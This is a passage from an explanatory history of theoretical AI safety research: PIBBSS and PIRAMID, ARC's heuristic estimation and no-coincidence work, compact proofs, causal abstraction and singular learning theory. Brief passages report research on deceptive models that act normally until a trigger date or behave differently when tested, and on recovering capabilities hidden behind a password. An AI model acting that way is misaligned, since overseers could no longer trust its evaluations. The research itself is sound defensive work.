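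Vaintrob and Hänni measure how hard a target function is by the chance that a network with random parameters matches it to within a given error. This chance shrinks roughly like e<sup>−Ns</sup> as the network's width N grows. They call s the reduced entropy, and it is larger for more complicated targets. With s = 0.1 and a width of 100 neurons, the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

They then ask how s grows with the number of inputs, d. Any function can be memorised with s around 2<sup>d</sup>, which for 50 inputs is about 10<sup>15</sup>. The interesting targets are those for which s grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of d, such as d³, which for 50 inputs is 125,000. For networks with a fixed number of layers, Vaintrob and Hänni proved that these are exactly the targets that an infinitely wide network can learn from a polynomial number of examples, and exactly those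 that a network of polynomial width can learn or represent. Infinite width therefore adds no learning ability of this kind.

To get from the infinite network to a small one, they sample its neurons. If the neurons followed a fixed distribution, this would be as simple as an opinion poll, but training has shaped the distribution and might have spread what it learned thinly over many directions. They split each neuron's activity into a few directions that the data strongly shaped, which they keep, and many that it barely affected, which they replace with fresh random noise. Then they prove that the output hardly changes on any input. For the converse, they take a small network that already works and replace each neuron with many slightly noisy copies. A random wide network has a fair chance of resembling the result, so s must be small.

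The choice of infinite limit matters because in an older, simpler limit the features stay fixed during training. The number of examples needed to learn some parities (whether a certain group of inputs contains an odd number of −1s) then grows faster than any fixed power of d, although small networks can compute them. The new theorem applies to an idealised learner that weighs all possible parameter settings. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that ordinary training behaves this way or that their constants are practical.

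This job suits someone who likes proving theorems, so it passes the skills test far more easily than the research posts Anthropic advertised in 2023, but it fails the questions test because it is not about agents.

### Teams, postdocs and grants

In July 2026, PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* announced an internal research division with three teams: learning theory, led by Vaintrob; interpretability tools, led by Andrew Mack; and artificial data, led by Ari Brill. Several of the division's leaders had started as affiliates. Brill's team generates data using percolation, a physical theory of how random clusters form. The team knows which features it built into the data, so researchers can check whether a sparse autoencoder finds them.

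In a progress report, PIRAMID described experiments with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example would change the network's output on another. In networks trained on modular addition, the kernel's main directions lined up with the sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues had found, and the match improved fastest near the point where the networks began to generalise. PIRAMID's most practical result came from a different method, which draws more on linear algebra than on renormalisation and searches for small parameter changes that have large effects. With fewer than 64 prompts, it recovered 85% of the performance that researchers had locked behind a password in a 70-billion-parameter model.

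PrincInt also helped to create posts outside its own organisation. The Fields Institute's Centre for Mathematical AI invited applications for two-year postdoctoral fellowships in mathematics for AI safety, run jointly with PrincInt in Toronto. According to PrincInt, they pay 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year, and the subjects include mean-field theory, renormalisation and the geometry of learning. A mathematician can take one without leaving academia. PrincInt's own fellowship lasts three months, and in the summer of 2026 it took place in London and paid $4,000 a month plus housing support.

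PrincInt has also tried to interest established academics. Its *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability* describes a workshop in April 2026 with speakers from Harvard, MIT and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Many participants knew only part of the AI safety literature, and many said at the end that they would like to collaborate or move into the area. Interest expressed at the end of a good workshop is weak evidence of how many will do so.

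Funding for the fellowship grew faster than its cohorts. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $239,000 for it in March 2023. In April 2025 it recommended three more grants totalling $1,686,290, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. At PIBBSS's estimate of $30,000 for each additional fellow, the 2025 grants would pay for about 56 three-month places if none of the money went on running costs. PIRAMID's funders include Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

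PIBBSS planned its first winter cohort, of about 20 people, for Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. Such a fellowship is at best a way into a job. Only the affiliateships, PIRAMID's own staff posts and the Toronto postdocs count as demand for researchers, and there have been far fewer of these than fellowships.

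### What the alumni would otherwise have done

In its call for Cape Town, PIBBSS (2026) said that over 73 alumni had gone on to "roles in government, AI safety labs, academia, and independent research". The programme had 38 fellows in its first two years and about 50 by January 2025, with another summer cohort planned for that year, so 73 may be close to the total number who had finished. The categories could also include a postdoc who returned to the same laboratory and subject. The figure does not show how many alumni work on AI safety, whether they have lasting jobs or what they would have done without the fellowship.

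Independent evidence is limited. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including PIBBSS. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship, so some of the "roles" in such totals are probably temporary too. The data cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay decided by hand who counted as working in AI safety.

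PIBBSS has mostly publicised the careers of scientists who already had a profession. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist with a doctorate from Caltech, became an affiliate and co-founded the research organisation Simplex. Fernando Rosas, who studies complex systems and had published more than 125 papers, recalled that he had no idea how to get into AI safety before he attended a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024. He became an affiliate and later co-wrote the renormalisation paper while keeping university posts in Britain. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a geometer at the University of Toronto, was a fellow in 2024, planned to bring students into the field, and led a discussion at the 2026 workshop. Weil is still a law professor and has joined the PIBBSS board.

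None of the four was an obvious candidate for MIRI. Nor were most of the 12 fellows whose plans the organisers thought they had changed in 2022, since someone who had barely heard of AI risk would not have been waiting for a job in agent foundations. If the organisers are right, PIBBSS mainly brought in people who would not otherwise have entered the field. That is a larger gain for the field than moving researchers between employers, but it does little for theorists who had hoped to join MIRI.

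A minority, however, came to work on agents. PIBBSS's 2024 call lists Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, and John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, as past mentors. Demski gave Soto a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment. If MIRI had still been expanding, it might well have tried to hire Soto, who instead received three months of support from the fellowship. Vaintrob has a longer-lasting post and the background in pure mathematics that MIRI used to look for. But Vaintrob was already working on superposition and grokking when PIBBSS made its offer in 2024, so even this appointment went to someone already in interpretability.

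## Formal theories of explanation as work for logicians and mathematicians, from 2022

Most interpretability researchers have worked without an exact definition of an explanation, relying on imperfect tests such as the one Elhage, Nanda and colleagues used for copying. From 2022 a few researchers proposed quite different definitions. An explanation might be an argument that yields a good estimate of what the network will do, a shortcut in a proof about the network, or a match between the network's inner workings and those of a simpler program.

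### Estimates that a new argument can overturn

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, in 2021. Its theory team wanted to train AI systems to report their internal beliefs honestly, which required a way to reason about networks too complicated for ordinary proofs, so it works on estimates instead. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from number theorists' habit of making estimates by presuming independence.

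A number close to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. To estimate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, a number theorist first multiplies the two probabilities, as if the events were independent. This default is called the presumption of independence. The number theorist then corrects the estimate for known correlations. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is such a prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and doubles the estimate. If x is not a multiple of 3, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the estimate to 1.5 times its original value. The corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes lower it to about 1.32 times. ARC calls such reasoning a heuristic argument, a formal but defeasible estimate that assumes independence until someone points out a correlation.

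Logic circuits are a simpler place to study the same process. Take three random bits a, b and c, and a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of these statements is true:

- a or b is 1, and a differs from c
- b or c is 1, and a differs from c

The "or" of two random bits is true with probability 3/4, and two random bits differ with probability 1/2, so each statement has probability 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8. If the statements were independent, exactly one would be true with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 0.47.

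But both statements contain "a differs from c", so the output is 1 only if that part is true and exactly one of the two "or" parts is true. Treating the "or" parts as independent given that a differs from c gives 1/2 × 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or about 0.19. However, the "or" parts share b. If b is 1, both are true and the output is 0. If b is 0 and a differs from c, exactly one is true and the output is 1. The true probability of a 1 is therefore 0.25. Christiano and colleagues use a three-bit circuit with the same first estimate and the same true value.

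They wanted a program that takes a quantity and a list of arguments and returns a best guess. They listed six properties it should have. For instance, its guess for a sum should equal the sum of its guesses, and an irrelevant argument should not change its guess. They knew of no program with all six, and their own best candidate sometimes gave probabilities below 0 or above 1. They also did not expect every valid argument to improve a guess. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1. A proof that the first is +1 should raise the estimate of their sum from 0 to 1, but if the other two are −1, the true sum is −1 and the new estimate is further off than the old one.

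### Failures too rare to find by testing

ARC intends its work for failures so rare that nobody would see one in testing. *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, describes a hypothetical AI system that causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the combined probability is 10<sup>−18</sup>, and a tester who ran the system on random inputs would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to measure it. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. But if the conditions are not independent, and the second and third always accompany the first, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

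Rare failures can also become common after testing ends. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

For this reason ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never rely on unseen inputs resembling the ones already checked. Suppose we predict from a simple argument that a network's average output over all n-bit inputs is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. A statistician would guess an average close to 1. ARC's estimator would count only the hundred known cases and return 100/2<sup>n</sup>, unless someone supplied a structural argument for more 1s. This approach makes more sense for a system that may recognise tests and behave differently during them than it would for an opinion poll.

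### The no-coincidence conjecture

An estimator that does not generalise from examples is useful only if the structural reasons exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. In 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into a conjecture about circuits.

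The circuits take 3n bits to 3n bits and are reversible, so different inputs give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 3, 64 inputs end in three zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1/8 chance of producing an output with the same ending, and the probability that none of them did would be (7/8)<sup>64</sup>, or about 1 in 5,000. When n is 10, the probability is about 10<sup>−445</sup>. Some circuits nevertheless have the property for an obvious reason; for example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

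According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit together with a short piece of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. If the 99% were replaced with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a much stronger claim about when short proofs exist. With 99%, the program can accept some circuits that lack the property, just as a reasonable heuristic argument can lead to a false conclusion.

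ARC had to discard earlier versions of the conjecture. In one, the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1, and a checker could have succeeded by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) offered a proof that a plausible extra assumption would strengthen the later version. ARC's researchers suspect that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, though they said a refutation might lead them to change direction.

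Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no method for finding the advice. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from reading the code than from running it. If a trained network were like that, an explanation might exist that nobody could extract. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the physicist Mike Winer describes a proposal to avoid this problem by watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that finding one is not much harder than training the network.

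### What the theory could do by 2026

In 2025 ARC adopted a more measurable goal, that a mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, met this goal for wide networks with random parameters. Their method calculates how each layer changes a statistical summary of the activations. The summary includes averages, variances and correlations and, if there is enough computing power, higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

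Tracking only averages can give the wrong answer even for a single ReLU. Suppose its input follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Applying ReLU to the average input gives 0. But ReLU sets negative inputs to 0 and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. A calculation that also tracks the spread of the inputs gives the correct average.

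Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of width n and fixed depth, their best method reaches a small squared error ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the advantage grows with the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and it did even better on rare events.

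This theorem has a practical benefit, though for untrained networks, and the method breaks down as networks get deeper. In 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, starting with networks of eight hidden layers.

Trained networks are much harder to explain, as ARC's *AlgZoo* showed with some very small ones. Each finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a 10-parameter network that handles two numbers, ARC's researchers worked through every case and predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers. In a 432-parameter network that handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, they found neurons that track the largest number so far, but they could not use this to estimate the network's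 accuracy as well as sampling does. They would regard matching sampling in this way as a major breakthrough.

### Five full-time researchers

Unlike Anthropic's interpretability team, ARC did not ask its researchers to be engineers. In a 2023 notice, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, it invited applications from people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had worked on alignment. Applicants took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, and most salaries were between $150,000 and $400,000. In 2026 ARC still treated experience with machine learning as a plus, not a requirement.

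The people it hired fit that description. Jacob Hilton, now its vice-president of research, has a doctorate in set theory, a branch of logic, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. Hilton worked at OpenAI before joining. George Robinson, a co-author of the paper on random networks, studied algebraic number theory at Oxford. Winer had been a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

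Most people who join ARC start as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks. In 2023 ARC expected to invite about half of its visitors to stay. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is a physicist's account of a shorter, two-week visit that followed a conversation with Winer at a workshop. ARC gave the visitor small problems suited to a background in statistical physics, and much of the daily work was arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

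However, there were few of them. In 2023 ARC's theory team had three permanent members and up to three temporary ones. It paused hiring in January 2024, the year MIRI closed its agent foundations team, and expected to reopen in the second half of the year. By autumn 2026 ARC had five full-time researchers, less than half the number MIRI had once planned for. Neither Neyman nor Xu was among the five.

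Christiano returned as executive director in 2026 and expected ARC to grow quickly. The first two jobs announced were for a chief of staff and an engineer to automate as much of ARC's technical work as possible, with a new hiring round for researchers to follow within a few months. Winer also wants to give well-defined problems to academics who already know the relevant mathematics, and the contest encourages entrants to use language models. ARC's demand for mathematics could therefore grow much faster than the number of posts it has for mathematicians.

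### Shorter proofs and what they cost

A proof, unlike a heuristic argument, guarantees its conclusion. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about it. They trained one-layer, attention-only transformers to output the largest of several numbers, then looked for short proofs of lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

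Suppose such a model reads four numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all 64<sup>4</sup> possible lists, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it uses no understanding of how the model works and takes 64 times as long for each number added to the list.

Someone who knows that the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it can use a shorter proof. As in the transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analysed, one table describes where the attention goes and another describes the effect of copying. Here each table has only 64 × 64 entries. The first step is to check that larger numbers receive more attention and that copying a number raises that number's own score the most. The second is to show that the model therefore gives the right answer whenever the gaps are large enough.

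The shorter proof is faster, but it has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. For example, the right answer might lead by 0.8, while ten small effects with no known pattern could each change the lead by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and a typical total is about 0.3. But a proof that does not examine them one by one has to allow for a total of 1.0, so it cannot guarantee an answer that the model nearly always gets right. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors", and it is the main reason their shorter proofs guaranteed less accuracy.

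The loss is informative because a more faithful account of the model leaves less to worst-case assumptions. Gross and colleagues found that they could grade an interpretation by the tightness of its bound. An attractive but vague account of a circuit will produce a poor bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this as a general method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity and works for explanations from any source.

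So far the evidence comes mainly from toy models. Gross and colleagues could not much shorten the part of the proof about copying, and their proofs revealed nothing new about how the models work. They suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones, which is the approach ARC pursues. Wilson Wu worked on compact proofs and singular learning theory before becoming one of ARC's five full-time researchers.

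Researchers working on compact proofs need some of the training that MIRI asked for in its 2016 advertisement for a type theorist. They have to turn an informal account into a program whose output is a guaranteed bound, and they also need enough linear algebra to control the errors. The work does not otherwise resemble MIRI's project, because a proof about a transformer that picks the largest number involves no self-reference.

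### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of whether a network reaches its answers in the way that a proposed algorithm does, whereas a proof of accuracy shows only that the answers are right. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses a task with four symbols in two pairs. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The paper describes a network built by hand to work this way, and notes that nobody can tell by looking at the weights whether a network trained on the task does the same.

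To test the idea, a researcher needs an alignment. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines this as a match between each variable in the algorithm and some of the network's internal numbers, with a rule for translating those numbers into values of the variable. The rule for the output is obvious, since a positive number might mean yes and anything else no. Researchers have to find the rules for the steps in between and check them by experiment.

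Researchers test whether a network implements an algorithm by swapping activations between inputs. On the input AABB both pairs match, so the answer is yes. On CDEE the first pair does not match. The researcher runs the network on AABB, but replaces the activations that supposedly record the first comparison with those from CDEE. With the same swap, the algorithm would compare a "no" with a "yes" and answer no. If the network's answer also changes to no, it passes. The share of swaps that a network passes is its interchange intervention accuracy. A network implements the algorithm if the two agree under all such swaps, a much stronger requirement than giving the same answers on ordinary inputs.

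*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) showed that if the translation rule can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network perfectly implements every algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal activations. A sufficiently complicated rule can then identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself, so the rule performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. In experiments with non-linear rules, networks with random, untrained weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%.

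One reply is to allow only linear rules, which blocks the proof. But a network may store information non-linearly, and a linear rule would then miss a computation the network performs. ARC faces the same difficulty and refuses to assume that features are linear.

Another possible reply is to allow complicated rules but count their complexity against the explanation. ARC's surprise accounting does something similar. For the 10-parameter network, its researchers counted 14 bits for checking the signs and sizes of parameters, 4 for comparing coefficients in four regions and about 22 for a near-equality in two others. They regard a network as fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. A translation rule that amounted to a table of all the inputs would fail such a test badly. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of accounting works for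 a large network, and a linear rule is much easier to use.

Research on causal abstraction requires people who are comfortable with formal causal models and can train networks and run thousands of swaps. They can do this work in ordinary interpretability jobs or university departments, so it is hard to tell how many positions causal abstraction has created and how many came from the growth of interpretability as a whole.

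### The distance from agent foundations

Of the three approaches, heuristic arguments are the closest to MIRI's old questions. Like them, logical induction assigns probabilities to facts that a reasoner could in principle deduce. Christiano and colleagues discuss it as related work, but explain why it would not solve their problem. A logical inductor learns which kinds of argument to trust from their past success. It would not automatically change its probability for a conjecture when shown a good heuristic argument, which is what ARC wants its estimator to do. Winer's account of ARC's research likewise relies on the best guesses of a smart gambler with limited computing power, such as a 50% chance that the trillionth digit of π is even. A researcher from MIRI would recognise this as the problem of logical uncertainty, so this part of ARC's work passes the questions test.

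Causal abstraction has a more superficial connection to agent foundations. It depends on what a system would have done if one of its internal states had been different, and Demski and Garrabrant's puzzle about the $5 and $10 bills raises a similar question. But their agent has to answer the question about itself, whereas an interpretability researcher can change the state from outside the network.

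ARC's plan eventually raises questions about agents and goals. Even if its estimators worked, someone would have to specify what behaviour to reward. Winer discusses two options that alignment theorists have debated for years. One is to make the AI defer to its user's future judgement, and the other is to have it act on its best guess about what an idealised version of the user would want. Winer calls the problem of what to reward the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. Progress requires a strong grasp of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of alignment as a whole, and Winer thinks few people have both.

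## How singular learning theory entered alignment research, 2022 to 2023

Singular learning theory (SLT) already existed, whereas ARC's theorists had to invent much of the mathematics they wanted. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, had developed SLT with students and collaborators over about 20 years, and few people outside their group had studied it.

SLT is a theory of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible setting of the parameters, called the prior. As data arrive, it raises the probability of the settings that predict them well, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior. Engineers instead train real networks by gradient descent, which moves a single setting in small steps that lower the loss. It was therefore doubtful from the start whether SLT would apply to the networks that alignment researchers care about.

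### Two models with two parameters

Textbook statistics assumes that every change to a parameter changes the model's predictions. Under this assumption, the number of parameters is a reasonable measure of the model's complexity. A model that breaks the assumption is called singular, and neural networks break it in several ways. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights does not change the predictions. If the outgoing weights are all zero, the incoming weights and bias can take any value without affecting the predictions.

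Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, said in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024) that the doubling trick alone would be a boring technicality, since every ReLU network allows it. Idle neurons are more interesting because some solutions have many and others have none.

A small example shows why the usual count is misleading. Suppose the input z is −1 or 1, equally often, and the correct answer is always 0. One model has parameters x and y and predicts x + yz. Its average squared error is x² + y², which is 0 only if both parameters are 0. Another model with the same parameters predicts xyz, so its average squared error is x²y². This is 0 whenever either parameter is 0, so the zero-error settings form a cross along the two axes.

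Both models have two parameters, but they differ in how many of their settings are nearly perfect. Let x and y range from −1 to 1, and measure the area of this square in which the error is below ε. For x² + y², that area is a disc of radius √ε:

V(ε) = πε

For x²y², it is a thickened cross. In the top right quarter of the square, y can go up to √ε/x, or all the way to 1 if x is smaller than √ε. Adding this up over x, and counting all four quarters, gives

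V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ln(1/√ε))

At ε = 0.0001 the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22, some 700 times as much.

Watanabe's theory describes a model by how fast this volume shrinks as ε goes to 0. For a very broad class of models it behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε<sup>λ</sup> (ln(1/ε))<sup>m−1</sup>

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1. The cross has λ = 1/2, and its extra logarithm means that m = 2.

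In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of parameters, so 2λ serves as an effective parameter count. By this count x + yz has two parameters and xyz has one. Counting only the directions in which the error curves upwards would instead find no parameters at the centre of the cross, because the error has no curvature there. The effective count can also be a fraction. If a model has one parameter w and its error is w⁴, the error is below ε on an interval of length 2ε<sup>1/4</sup>, so λ is 1/4 and the model has half an effective parameter.

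### How more data changes the preferred solution

The learning coefficient matters because it affects which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. Take a region of parameter space around a solution with average loss L, where loss means the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the data. After n samples, the data have multiplied the solution's probability by about e<sup>−nL</sup>. They can hardly distinguish it from neighbouring settings whose loss is within about 1/n of its own, and those settings fill a volume of about V(1/n). Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

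free energy ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Regions with lower free energy have higher probability. The formula leaves out terms that stay bounded as n grows. In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a score statisticians have long used to compare models.

Suppose one solution is crude and another is more accurate, with a loss lower by 0.001 but a λ higher by 10. If they have the same multiplicity, the accurate solution has an advantage of 0.001n from its lower loss and a penalty of 10 log n from its higher λ. With 100,000 samples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is 115, so the learner's odds favour the crude solution by more than 3 million to 1. The two terms are equal at roughly 117,000 samples. With 130,000, the odds favour the accurate solution by about 200,000 to 1. This near-complete reversal after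 a modest increase in data is a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

The same formula also gives the expected loss on new data. The free energy of the whole model is the total loss a Bayesian learner accumulates while predicting the samples one at a time, so its expected loss on the next sample is the increase in free energy, about L + λ/n. For a network with a million parameters and 10,000 samples, the textbook count would put the excess over L at 50, which would make the predictions useless. If λ were only 50, the excess would be 0.005. A model with far more parameters than data therefore does not necessarily predict badly.

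### Where algebraic geometry comes in

Most losses are harder to handle than a disc or a cross. The loss (x² − y³)² is 0 along a curve with a sharp point at the origin. On the smooth parts of the curve λ is 1/2, but at the sharp point it is 5/12, which can't be found by counting free directions. In a network, the settings where the loss is 0 can form many such surfaces that cross one another in thousands of dimensions.

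In 1964 the algebraic geometer Heisuke Hironaka proved a theorem called resolution of singularities. It implies that any analytic loss, meaning one that a power series describes near every point, looks like a simple product of powers in suitable new coordinates. Watanabe saw that λ can be read directly from the product.

For x² + y², one suitable choice is x = u and y = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), and the factor 1 + v² is never 0, so it does not affect λ. The new coordinates also stretch areas by a factor of |u|. If a coordinate appears to the power 2k in the loss and to the power h in the stretching factor, it contributes (h + 1)/(2k). λ is the smallest contribution, and m is the number of coordinates that contribute it. Here u contributes (1 + 1)/2, so λ = 1, as before. The loss x²y² is already a product and needs no new coordinates. Both x and y contribute (0 + 1)/2, so λ = 1/2 and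 m = 2.

Nobody can calculate λ by hand for a large network. In 2023 theorists had exact values or bounds only for simple cases, such as shallow networks and networks without ReLUs. *The Local Learning Coefficient*, published that August, offered a way to estimate λ around a single trained network by sampling nearby parameter settings.

### A mathematician who first said no

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who has a background in mathematics, was giving a talk on singular learning theory (SLT) by May 2021, according to the slides for *Singular Information Geometry*. Gietelink Oldenziel later emailed Murfet to ask what SLT could contribute to alignment. Murfet did not answer the first email, but after another attempt replied that SLT probably could not contribute anything.

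Murfet had spent decades on algebraic geometry and the mathematics of string theory, then several years on logic. The success of the Go program AlphaGo and early evidence that networks improve predictably with more data had suggested that deep learning might contain some serious mathematics. Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* looked like a way to study it, although Murfet at first thought the book's central idea could not be true. The alignment research that made immediate sense to Murfet seemed far from statistics. It was the work on agents by Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, which MIRI had singled out in 2020.

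Murfet's reasons for changing course were partly personal. He told Filan in the interview that he had always thought of mathematics as adding a brick to a wall that humanity builds together, perhaps decades before someone else would have added it. If machines would soon do the same work in 20 seconds for five cents, he had less reason to spend a career on it. Conversations with a former master's student, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, also contributed to the change. By the middle of 2023, Murfet had an idea of how phase transitions might help explain what forms inside a network.

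Meanwhile, others were explaining SLT to the alignment community. Jesse Hoogland, who had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health technology company, wrote an introduction while at MATS, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023), published in January. In June, Liam Carroll, who had written a master's thesis on SLT, began a more detailed series of posts, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Carroll thought AI researchers had neglected the theory because of its difficult geometry and its Bayesian setting.

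The first summit on SLT and alignment ran from 19 June to 1 July 2023. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) describes a week of free tutorials, streamed from the Topos Institute in Berkeley, and a week of research talks. Watanabe gave the keynote address. Daniel Filan, who had once politely wished Hoogland well with "this weird math theory", took a week off to attend the lectures. That autumn there was a four-day workshop in Amsterdam, a hackathon with a group in Melbourne and a week-long conference in Oxford with academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. In October, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden announced Timaeus, a research organisation built around SLT.

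Murfet is an unusual case on the people test. A mathematician who had worked in logic for years and found agent foundations the most readable part of the field looks like someone MIRI might have recruited. But Murfet had a university post, was not looking for a job in alignment, and entered the field through a different branch of mathematics. Hoogland and van Wingerden went from physics into business and then into alignment, and neither is known to have sought work in agent foundations.

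### Watching a network develop

Less than two weeks after the summit, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden published a research plan, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023). They took the name from developmental biology, which explains an organism by the steps in its growth from an embryo. Mechanistic interpretability usually starts with a trained network. The plan was to follow a network through training instead, look for phase transitions and work out what structure forms at each one. Developers might then be able to stop a training run if a dangerous capability or value began to form.

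Their main examples were the induction heads and toy models of superposition that Anthropic's team had studied, where structure sometimes appears abruptly. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure, though not necessarily all of it, forms this way to make phase transitions a good way to organise the study of networks. They hoped to know within about six months whether this was right.

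The plan left a gap between two meanings of "phase transition". In SLT, a phase transition happens when the posterior jumps from one region to another as the number of samples grows. In discussions of training, the term usually means that the loss levels off and then suddenly drops. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of these drops are also transitions in the SLT sense, because the shape of the loss governs both. They admitted that the comparison with physics was awkward, since a single training run is like a single particle, and physicists do not attribute phase transitions to one particle.

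A commenter on Timaeus's announcement asked whether anyone had established such transitions outside toy models. One of the researchers replied that nobody had, but that there was a way to look for them. If training moves to a solution with a lower loss but a higher λ, a Bayesian learner would make the same move at some amount of data, as in the example with 117,000 samples. If the new solution has both a lower loss and a lower λ, it is better in both respects, and the formula predicts no such switch. Researchers had already made this comparison in the toy model of superposition. By February 2024, Timaeus was calling the changes it found in a small language model "developmental stages", because they could take many training steps.

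The plan attracted theorists from the older tradition. In a later review, Kosoy called it one of the most interesting research programmes in alignment because it applied powerful mathematics directly to deep learning, but thought that generalisation, not phase transitions, should be central. John Wentworth made a stronger case for phase transitions than the plan itself did. He argued that they matter most for safety because a network changes gradually between them, which gives an observer time to see where it is heading.

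In logic, the Curry-Howard correspondence treats certain programs as proofs, so each can be read as a record of how it was built from basic rules. Hoogland and colleagues wanted to treat the history of a network's transitions as a similar record, with each transition as a step. This was an analogy and not a result, but the type theorists MIRI advertised for in 2016 would have understood it at once.

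Murfet also connected SLT with a worry that Nate Soares of MIRI had described in 2022, that an AI system's capabilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Developers influence a model's behaviour mostly by changing its training data. Some patterns in the data, such as arithmetic, explain many examples, and a model may store them more deeply than the patterns developers add to make it behave well. When conditions change, the shallower patterns could break first. Murfet hoped that the order in which structures form would show which patterns are deep, but acknowledged that the idea had little support so far. SLT therefore bears on one of MIRI's concerns but does not address MIRI's technical problems about agents. On the questions test, it does somewhat better than the early circuits work and worse than ARC's research on logical uncertainty.

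### Skalse's objection

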